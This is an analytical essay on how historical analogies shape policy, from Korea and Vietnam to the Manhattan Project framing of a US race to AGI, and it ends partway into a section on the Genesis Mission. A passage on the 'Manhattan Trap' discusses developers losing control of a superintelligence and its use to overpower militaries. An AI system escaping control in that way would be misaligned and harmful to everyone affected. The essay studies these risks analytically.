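# How nuclear, Manhattan Project, Asilomar and social media analogies are used in AI policy

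## What a historical analogy does in a policy decision

Governments, companies and researchers must make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) with little experience of anything like it, so they often reason from older technologies. Some compare AI with the atomic bomb and conclude that rival powers should limit it by treaty and inspection. Some think of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and want the state to fund a similar effort. Others cite Asilomar, the California conference centre where biologists met in 1975 and agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves. Many legislators compare AI with social media, which they believe they left unregulated for too long.

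A historical analogy is an argument that because a present situation resembles a past one in some respects, it will or should resemble it in others. The past event is the source case and the present problem is the target case. In *Analogies at War*, a study of how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam, Khong (1992) writes the argument as AX:BX::AY:BY. If event A had features X and Y, and event B has feature X, then B will also have Y. The inference is only as good as the connection between X and Y. For example, two wars may both take place in Asian countries with a communist north and an anti-communist south, but that similarity alone is not enough to predict how the second war will end.

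A critic who rejects a historical analogy because the two cases differ has to show that the difference affects the outcome, since any two cases differ in some way. The historian David Hackett Fischer called a "perfect analogy" a contradiction in terms. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* repeats his remark and explains that an exact replica of an episode would be identical to it, not analogous.

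### The six diagnostic tasks

Scholars disagree about whether such arguments change what governments do. Sceptics hold that leaders decide on grounds of power or domestic politics and look for a precedent afterwards, to persuade Congress and the public. Khong, a political scientist who worked from declassified papers and interviews with senior officials, thinks that analogies come in earlier, while leaders are still trying to understand what is going on. On this account a decision-maker can get six things from an analogy, which Khong calls diagnostic tasks:

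- a definition of the situation
- an estimate of what is at stake
- a suggested response
- a prediction of whether that response will succeed
- a judgement of whether it is morally right
- a warning of the dangers that come with it

Success, morality and danger are all questions about the response, so they arise only once somebody has one in mind.

The Korean War shows how a historical analogy works in a policy decision. Communist North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. An American-led force under the United Nations flag drove the invaders back, but when it advanced into the North towards the Chinese border, China sent in its own army. The fighting stopped in 1953 roughly where it had started, with South Korea still independent. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had to decide what to do about South Vietnam, whose government was losing to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North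 Vietnam.

Johnson's officials, with Korea in mind, defined the situation in Vietnam as an attack by one state on another. In its official account of the war, published in 1965 as "Aggression from the North", the State Department denied that it was "a spontaneous and local rebellion". If North Vietnam was an aggressor, the stakes went well beyond South Vietnam. Johnson, in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, presents a worry of Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, as central to the policy: Rusk did not know where the communist powers would stop if they saw America abandon a commitment. That fear dated back to the 1938 Munich conference, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The Korea and Munich analogies are hard to separate, because President Harry Truman had seen the invasion of Korea as a repeat of Hitler's early moves.

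The Korean analogy also suggested a response, sending American troops, and a reason to expect success, since South Korea had survived. Sending troops looked morally right because the United States would again be helping the victim of an attack. The danger was China. According to HistoryNet, American policymakers widely assumed that China would intervene in Vietnam as it had in Korea when foreign troops entered the North. The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* for 21 July 1965 reflects this worry, with defence secretary Robert McNamara and national security adviser McGeorge Bundy both stressing that the United States must show it is not trying to take over North Vietnam.

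This last task matters most to Khong's case because it affected how the United States fought as well as whether it did. In the air, Johnson could order occasional reprisals, a massive and continuous bombing campaign, or graduated attacks that officials called the "slow squeeze". On the ground, he could withdraw, carry on as before or send 100,000 troops. Harsher plans also included calling up the reserves and using the Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, against the North. Johnson chose the slow squeeze and the 100,000 troops, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted more. Khong argues that a wish to contain communism, or to keep America's word, explains why Johnson went in but not why he chose the milder options, since the harsher ones would have served those aims at least as well. He attributes that choice to the memory of China's entry into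 the Korean War in 1950.

The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Johnson had reasons to keep the war small that had nothing to do with Korea. A bigger war would have interfered with his domestic programme, and a clash with China or the Soviet Union might have turned nuclear. Lin (2004), in *China and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, also connects gradual escalation with the possibility of Chinese intervention, but Johnson could have feared that in 1965 without thinking about China's intervention in Korea in 1950.

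Officials did make the connection to Korea among themselves, however. George Ball, the under secretary of state and the administration's best-known dissenter, used Korea to argue for restraint. He warned Johnson that nobody knew how much bombing would bring China into the war. "We did not measure the threshold adequately in Korea," he wrote in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, from the department's 1966 records. NYSEAN's *Americanizing The Vietnam War*, a teaching case on the decisions of 1964 and 1965, covers how both sides used the Korean analogy and drew contradictory lessons from it. The analogy could support intervention or restraint, depending on whether an official focused on how the Korean War began or on what happened near the Chinese border.

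### Surface and structural similarity

Vietnam resembled Korea in its political geography, with a communist north, an anti-communist south backed by the United States, and China next door, but the two wars may have had different causes. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major communist powers directed the war in Korea so closely that local communists' aims hardly mattered, while the conflict in Vietnam had indigenous roots. If so, the Korean remedy would not have worked in Vietnam. Driving back an invading army more or less settled the war in Korea, but it would have left the insurgents in the villages of South Vietnam.

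Psychologists distinguish surface similarity from structural similarity. Surface similarity is a likeness in visible features, such as famous scientists, great danger or a rival power. Structural similarity is a likeness in the causal relations that produced the past outcome. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of a dishwasher, which may look like a clothes dryer but works quite differently. A bathtub looks nothing like the atmosphere, but the water in the tub and the carbon dioxide in the air both rise for as long as more flows in than flows out. Someone who understands the tub can correctly work out that carbon dioxide will fall only when removal exceeds emissions. This analogy still has a limit that is important for policy, because a bathtub responds to the tap almost at once, whereas carbon dioxide levels take decades to respond to a change in emissions.

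People are much better at using a structural similarity than at thinking of one. Gentner and Smith describe a 1980 experiment in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a difficult puzzle. About 10% solved it unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had first read a story on a different subject with the same kind of solution. When the experimenters hinted that the story might be useful, the figure rose to around 90%. So most people had remembered the story and could apply it, but hadn't connected it with the puzzle. People are usually reminded of a past case by similar objects and settings.

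This suggests that the damage often happens early, when somebody says "this is like Korea" and nobody asks what else it might be like. But surface similarity can't fully explain the choice of analogy in 1965. The closest case on the surface was the French war, fought in Vietnam against the same communist movement until the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong counts Dien Bien Phu, Korea and Munich as the three analogies that mattered in the debate, but Dien Bien Phu had the least influence. Johnson's advisers knew about the French war but mostly preferred the comparison with Korea, which had gone better and which they had been through themselves. Ease of recall probably influenced that preference, and wishful thinking may have as well.

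### How an analogy assigns roles

Anyone who accepts an analogy also has to work out who in the present corresponds to whom in the past. Psychologists call this mapping. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) studied it during the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Supporters of the war compared Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, with Hitler, while opponents compared the war with Vietnam.

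In the two days after the fighting began, Spellman and Holyoak asked psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam was Hitler, whether or not they agreed. The students then had to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush. Bush could be matched to Churchill, who stood up to Hitler early, or to Franklin Roosevelt, an American president whose country supplied most of the Allies' arms, although it stayed out of the war until Japan bombed it.

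Of the 122 students who attempted the task, only 42 gave answers that met the criteria for the main analysis. Many of the others could not think of a counterpart for Bush. Among the 42, students who matched Bush with Roosevelt usually matched the United States with itself, and those who matched him with Churchill usually matched the United States with Britain. The match for the United States also affected the match for Saudi Arabia. Of the 16 students who matched the United States with itself and found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. None of the seven who had already used Britain for the United States chose it again for Saudi Arabia, and most of them picked France.

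A second study, with 76 students in February and March 1991, tested whether the experimenters could shift the roles students assigned to Bush and the United States. Each student read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but different in emphasis. One emphasized Churchill and Britain, and another Roosevelt and the United States. The other two tried to split the pairs, for example by praising Churchill as a leader while stressing what America did as a nation. Fifty students gave a single clear answer for both Bush and the country.

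| Role for Bush | Role for the United States of 1991 | First study (42 students) | Second study (50 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt | United States | 21 | 20 |
| Churchill | Britain | 13 | 24 |
| Roosevelt | Britain | 2 | 5 |
| Churchill | United States | 6 | 1 |

Readers matched leader and country as a pair in 81% of the answers in the first study and 88% in the second. The histories influenced whom they matched with Bush. Two of the histories tried to separate a leader from a country, but 86% of their readers kept the pair together, usually by keeping the leader the history suggested and changing the country to fit. Spellman and Holyoak explain this with a computer model in which possible matches strengthen or suppress one another until a coherent set remains. They compare the result to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to flip between two orientations and never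 settles in between.

The students in the experiments were given the analogy ready-made and had nothing to decide. Spellman and Holyoak remark that it would hardly exaggerate to say that the United States went to war over an analogy, but they did not test that. They did show that accepting one match leads people to accept others, and that a speaker can change which matches people make, without saying anything false, by choosing which parts of the history to tell. An official who likens China's AI companies to Nazi Germany's bomb programme has more or less likened America's to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, before anyone has asked whether there is a race.

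### Who gets the blame

The roles in a historical analogy also imply who is to blame. If Saddam is Hitler, then Kuwait is an innocent victim, and few people will look into the quarrel between Iraq and Kuwait. Khong's six tasks do not cover blame. The moral task involves judging the options, such as whether it would be right to send troops or wrong to stay out, and a leader can do that without deciding who caused the trouble.

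Research on the news helps explain how an analogy assigns blame. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that favours a particular reading. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American reporting. Journalists treated a foreign civil war as the problem, named communist rebels as its cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

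Khong's and Entman's accounts both include a definition of the problem and a remedy. They differ on moral judgement, which in Entman's account applies to whoever caused the problem and to the effects of what they did. In the Korean analogy, the blame falls on North Vietnam and its communist allies. The analogy also leaves things out, and Entman thinks omissions can matter as much as what a frame includes. If South Vietnam is fighting off an invasion, its government does not have to explain why so many of its own citizens have joined the rebels. Before the Gulf War, American leaders debated whether to attack at once or give sanctions more time, with war likely later. Hardly anyone in that debate proposed negotiations between Iraq and Kuwait, so the news hardly covered the idea.

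Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. He also cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease that threatens 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as letting 400 die. The effect is large, but it comes from the wording of two options in an unfamiliar problem, and policymakers who have worked on an issue for years may be harder to sway.

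### Five tests for guiding and justifying uses

The same caution applies to analogies. In a guiding use, the analogy helps to produce the decision. In a justifying use, somebody cites it to defend a choice made on other grounds. The speech may be word for word the same in both cases, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Five questions help:

- Did the analogy come before the choice?
- Did its users rely on it in private as well as in public?
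- Does the policy copy details peculiar to the source case?
- Did its users respond to contrary evidence?
- Would their interests explain the choice without it?

The question about timing is the simplest, and it is mainly useful for ruling out an analogy's influence, since an analogy that first appears after a decision cannot have guided it. For Vietnam, the answer depends on which decision is meant. Worry that China would intervene as it had in Korea was already influencing strategy in 1964, before Johnson settled on gradual escalation, but America's commitment to South Vietnam predated his presidency.

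Private use of an analogy is better evidence, because people have less reason to perform. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note Johnson scribbled to himself while considering whether to intervene in Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich." Remarks in closed meetings are weaker evidence, because officials also try to persuade each other. Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, may have been sincere when he compared staying out of Vietnam with Munich at the meeting of 21 July 1965, but he was also arguing for intervention.

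Details copied from a past case are evidence that the analogy influenced a decision, because justifying the decision doesn't require them. A president who only wants to rally the public can talk about aggression and resolve. Worry about coming too close to China's border comes from one episode in one war, so if it affects the choice of targets and troop numbers, that war has probably had some influence. This test works best when nothing in the present situation would have led to the same detail, which is only partly true of the worry about China.

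Reactions to contrary evidence are harder to interpret, because people who truly rely on an analogy may not reconsider it when the likeness breaks down. Khong holds that an analogy, once adopted, makes people notice what fits it and discount what doesn't, so stubbornness is compatible with sincere belief as well as with indifference. The Vietnam records contain many examples of stubbornness. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly argued without success that Vietnam was not another Munich. Two years before writing "Aggression from the North", William Jorden reported in a memo, reproduced by DocsTeach, that most Viet Cong manpower came from the South's own population. After Ball wrote a long dissent in October 1964, the assistant secretary William Bundy followed with a 42-page paper that, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, did not attempt to answer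 all of Ball's arguments. Johnson, however, recalled in his memoir that he and his advisers discussed Ball's approach at length in 1965, that most of the advisers worried more about the results of pulling out, and that he felt Ball had neither made a convincing enough case nor offered a workable alternative. Johnson made the decision himself, so his memoir is not the best evidence on this point.

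It is easier to judge whether an analogy guided a policy once the analogy has been shown to be flawed. If the policy then changes, the analogy was probably guiding it, but if the policy stays the same and its defenders cite a different historical case, the analogy was probably only rhetorical.

Interests can explain almost any choice if it is described broadly enough. Anti-communism and a concern for credibility are enough to explain why an American president would fight in Vietnam, but they don't obviously explain why he would choose the slow squeeze. An analyst should therefore test whether interests explain the choice of that particular option over the alternatives that were on the table, as Khong does.

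The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* makes a more basic objection, that people who reach for historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. If that is right, somebody could use an analogy early, privately and sincerely, and still be using it to reach a conclusion they already leaned towards. Copied details and a comparison of the options are somewhat better tests than timing or privacy, since they concern the policy itself and don't require anyone to infer the user's motives. On those two tests, there is a fair case that the Korea analogy influenced how Johnson fought in Vietnam, but a much weaker case that it caused the intervention.

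## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises the United States Congress on China, proposed a new Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists the proposal first among the ten recommendations that the commissioners considered most important. All twelve commissioners approved the annual report.

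They wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In particular, they asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide the money. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the top priority level for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

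The commissioners did not say how much to spend, and the Reuters reporters Martina and Tong (2024) noted that they gave no specific investment strategy. The recommendation also did not specify who would run the programme, how it would protect its secrets or what the government would do with AGI. The goal was also unclear, because the commissioners described AGI in two ways. They defined it as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every domain, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is a stricter standard that a system meeting the first could easily miss.

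Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were contracts with industry to reach a national objective, and that he expected an AGI project to work the same way. So the comparison mostly conveyed scale and urgency. The DX rating comes closest to copying a detail from the 1940s, since the bomb project also had priority for scarce materials.

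### The evidence that China was racing

The commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI," but the Chinese efforts described in the commission's chapter on the subject, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), do not amount to a project to build AGI. They include a 2017 national plan to lead in AI by 2030, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and military contracts for AI in autonomous vehicles and surveillance. The chapter also mentions Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964.

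The commission's own evidence mostly showed the United States ahead of China, with leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Engineers and industry insiders told the New York Times in early 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, put the gap at two years or more.

The day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it lacked evidence that China was racing to build AGI, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all in the sections recommending that America race to build it. China's 2017 plan set a target for the size of the AI industry, which Lovely read as ordinary industrial ambition. Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent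 "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". These mistakes are embarrassing but don't affect the report's argument much. The missing evidence weakens it more, although Lovely did not claim that China definitely wasn't racing.

Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Kuiken later gave Axios a different justification. He said Americans should assume that China could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This sounded more plausible after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier in January 2025. By May Kuiken was assuming that China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

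Helberg had made a factual claim, whereas Kuiken was arguing for precaution under uncertainty. Precaution can be sensible, but it's hard to see what evidence would change the mind of someone who reasons this way. They would take good visible models from China as confirmation of the threat, and poor ones as a sign that China was hiding better models.

The Manhattan Project comparison led the commissioners to blame the danger on Beijing and American complacency. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. In this comparison, the companies building the technology are contractors, much as they would be in a war.

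In 2025 the commission instead put a new federal body for economic statecraft at the top of its list of recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### Aschenbrenner's proposal

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years before the commissioners' proposal about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which makes a security case for government involvement, the idea reached the mainstream in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems.

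According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a Manhattan Project. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because, as a chapter summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) puts it, "No startup can handle superintelligence". In the essay's chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the government will be at the helm and that the leading AI companies will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). The forecast makes the proposal easier to accept, because if the state is going to take over anyway, people can only argue about when and how well it does so.

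The essay appeared five months before the commission's recommendation, which suggests that it influenced the commission but doesn't prove it. The two plans also differ. Aschenbrenner wanted the state to direct AI research under something like military security. The commissioners kept the idea of a race to AGI and the Manhattan Project name, but asked for contracts, money and priority for the companies as they were.

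Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment firm focused on AGI, and Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company. These interests make it harder to tell how much the historical analogy shaped their views, though they are no reason to think either man insincere.

### The case for a crash programme

Supporters can offer three reasons for a state-led effort: speed, security and public control. They don't all depend on China.

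The state could speed up some of the work by moving AI orders to the front of the queue, committing funds for years ahead and, if it went as far as Aschenbrenner expects, pooling chips that rival companies now use separately. The need for public money is a weaker argument than it looks, because private spending is already so high. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP, which Aschenbrenner equates to about $100 billion a year today. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital goods in 2025, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion by the same estimates, though Bank of America put China's total at up to $98 billion.

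Security is a better reason for a Manhattan Project. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can be copied like any other file, and a company can't be expected to hold off a foreign intelligence service alone. Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* says China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab already. Governments have more experience than companies in vetting staff, catching spies and guarding sites. Someone who doubts that China is racing to build AGI could still support a government project for this reason, since China could steal models either way.

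The case for public control starts from the possibility that superintelligence could let its owner overpower any army. Few people would want that owner to be a private company, whereas a government at least has to answer to voters and courts. Aschenbrenner relies on this argument when he writes that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* sets that line beside Aschenbrenner's professed belief in the private sector.

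Speed is the only one of these reasons that needs a rival close behind, and it's the one the commission's measures mainly serve.

### Two earlier races

The original Manhattan Project began with a reasonable but mistaken belief that Germany had a head start on the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many physicists who had fled Hitler assumed Germany was ahead because they knew how good their former colleagues were.

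Early in 1942, however, German army officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who came away with much the same impression. That same month, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for making bomb material. Germany kept up a modest effort to build a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Allied investigators did not learn how far behind the Germans were until late 1944, when they found papers in Strasbourg. The United States continued its project anyway and dropped the bombs on Japan.

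The "missile gap" was a different kind of mistake. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Americans worried that it would soon have large numbers of intercontinental missiles. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have 100 of them in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four, while the United States had dozens. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

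In 1958, analysts estimated what Soviet industry *could* build, and politicians treated the estimate as what it was building. Helberg similarly treats China, a capable and ambitious rival, as one that has decided to sprint for AGI.

American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Kuiken's worry about surprise therefore also has some historical support. The precedents can't settle whether China is racing, but they suggest that a government should keep checking and decide beforehand what it will do if there turns out to be no race.

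### China's aims and its distance from the frontier

The US can check much more about its rival's progress today than it could in 1942. Most Chinese AI companies publish their model weights, so anyone can test the models, and China's government publishes its AI plans.

Those plans are mainly about using AI. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers wanted AI as a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy in factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories, and were not trying to achieve AGI. Luong reaches a similar conclusion in a paper for the commission that had called for the race 16 months earlier. China's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 organises policy around widespread adoption. Part of the confusion may come from translation, because the Chinese term often translated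 as AGI refers to broadly capable AI and doesn't imply that the system equals human intelligence.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. If it has adapted, its aims could change once it had more chips. Chinese companies also have aims of their own. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both said they want to build AGI, and they might build it without the government deciding to pursue it.

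The gap between the United States and China in AI has also narrowed since 2024. American developers still have far more computing power. In Luong's comparison for 2025, the largest American training run (xAI's Grok 4) used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max). Yet in January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a widely used composite of benchmarks, at a quarter of the price. By most measures, though, the best American models kept a narrow lead, and in late 2026 the best open Chinese models were still some months behind.

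Helberg was closer to the truth about China's progress than Lovely's readers might have expected, but there is still about as little public evidence of a state-led effort to reach AGI first as there was in 2024. The United States and China are certainly competing over technology, markets and military uses. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that who is ahead may depend on how one defines the competition, and that Americans tend to define it as a race to AGI. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) accepts that the race is real but draws a different lesson from the 1940s, namely that China is copying America's investment in talent and steady research funding. Anyone who agreed would presumably want to put more money into universities before data centres.

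If the physicist Steve Hsu is right about China, an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win, by showing China that AGI was possible and worth having. Hsu met investors, officials and researchers there, and his impression was that they were quietly confident of catching up a few years after any American breakthrough and felt no need to spend heavily first. His account comes second-hand from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Lovely reprinted, and it predates DeepSeek's breakthrough, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

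### The Manhattan Trap

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. It traces the belief that coming second by a few months would be a disaster to these ideas. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the third idea for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing irrational.

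They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, they argue, a race brings three dangers.

The earliest risk is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the other side's data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. It might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might hold back if it didn't know how far the project had got, but a project on this scale would be very hard to hide. It might also hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then it must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

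If the project survives, its developers may lose control of the AI they have built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if the racers' own assumptions are right, because a system could gain a decisive lead over every army and every other AI only if its abilities rose very quickly. Methods of control would then have to keep up, while competition drew resources away from developing them.

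If the project succeeded, whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat China could also overpower the rest of the United States. This is a serious objection to the argument for public control, because a hurried, secret project would give that power to a few officials and would be public only in that the government owned it.

Some supporters of racing accept the dangers but think the race is unavoidable, since each side gains by defecting from any agreement. Katzke and Futerman reply that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back provided that the other does too. They illustrate it with the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell is for the state on the left. (Their own table has the two unequal cells the other way round, which by the usual convention would reward a state for holding back while its rival raced. The version here follows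 their text.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. That is why Katzke and Futerman think verification (checking that others are keeping an agreement) could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

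The result depends heavily on the table's zero payoff for being at a rival's mercy, which is only slightly worse than the payoff for a race between both states. If that payoff were −100 instead, the state would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman would say that a race is almost as deadly as defeat, but people who want to race usually think they would survive it.

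In another of the paper's examples, which supports the same conclusion, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, with consequences it considers equally bad. A country that cares only about its own survival will build. It would stop only if it were convinced that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%, which requires more than 90% confidence in China's restraint, not 11%.

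Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder. Chinese companies' success with much less computing power suggests that this concession matters. Satellites also can't show what a data centre is training, and companies use similar buildings to develop and run commercial models.

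The prediction of war is also questionable. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own rather than attacking. The precedent is imperfect because the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent to lose at the time. Katzke and Futerman treat theft as an alternative to attack, but the original Manhattan Project supports that part of their argument more than the part about war.

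Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against someone who holds both assumptions in full, as Aschenbrenner more or less does. It is weaker against the commission, which asked for AGI. They accept that the benefits of AGI might come from spreading it through the economy, in which case the first developer might gain no decisive advantage. They also don't object to the United States seeking a general technological lead. If Chan and Luong are right about China's aims, mutual restraint on superintelligence might require Beijing to give up fairly little.

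Others have since developed the argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

### How long a secret project could keep its lead

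A crash programme is only worth the risk if the lead lasts, and the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It kept the bomb secret from the American public and its wartime enemies, but not from the Soviet Union. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, independently passed design information to Soviet intelligence during the war, even though the site was remote and guarded and officials censored the mail. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

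Fuchs and Hall acted largely out of conviction, so better pay would probably not have stopped them. Katzke and Futerman think AI scientists' changing views of superintelligence would similarly make a modern project hard to secure. Stricter security could also put off talented researchers, and concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to attack.

AI might be harder to protect than the bomb in one respect. The stolen designs saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took until 1949. Someone who stole the weights of a finished AI model would have the model itself and need only enough chips to run it. China's shortage of advanced chips would limit how many copies it could run, but the stolen model would still be useful.

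This strengthens the argument for protecting AI companies from spies, whether or not the government starts a crash programme, and makes it unwise to plan on a lead of many years. Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two: sabotage China's projects, threaten to bomb them, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up? The commissioners recommended getting to AGI first without saying which of these they had in mind.

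## The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project compared

The commission could only advise, but the Department of Energy runs laboratories that date back to the Manhattan Project, and its new secretary soon made the same comparison. In Los Alamos in February 2025, three weeks after taking office, Chris Wright called AI "the next Manhattan Project". He was standing outside the former home of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, according to Kirsten Laskey in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*.

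Later that week Wright went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the bomb. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, adding that the United States had to win this race as it had to win the first (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was with him. That day, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories were trying out AI models, including OpenAI's.

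Wright's remedy was largely about electricity. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he said America would win the AI race but must first "unleash our energy dominance". He also promised to promote nuclear power at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply AI. Wright had run an oilfield services company and presumably would have wanted more energy production anyway, so he seems to have used the analogy to justify it.

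The department later posted on X that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win. In July, Wright posted that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". The same day, President Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centres and energy, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* (2025). These remarks applied the comparison to more or less the whole American AI industry, but four months later Trump applied it to something much narrower.

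### What the executive order requires

Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He describes a race for "global technology dominance" but doesn't name a rival.

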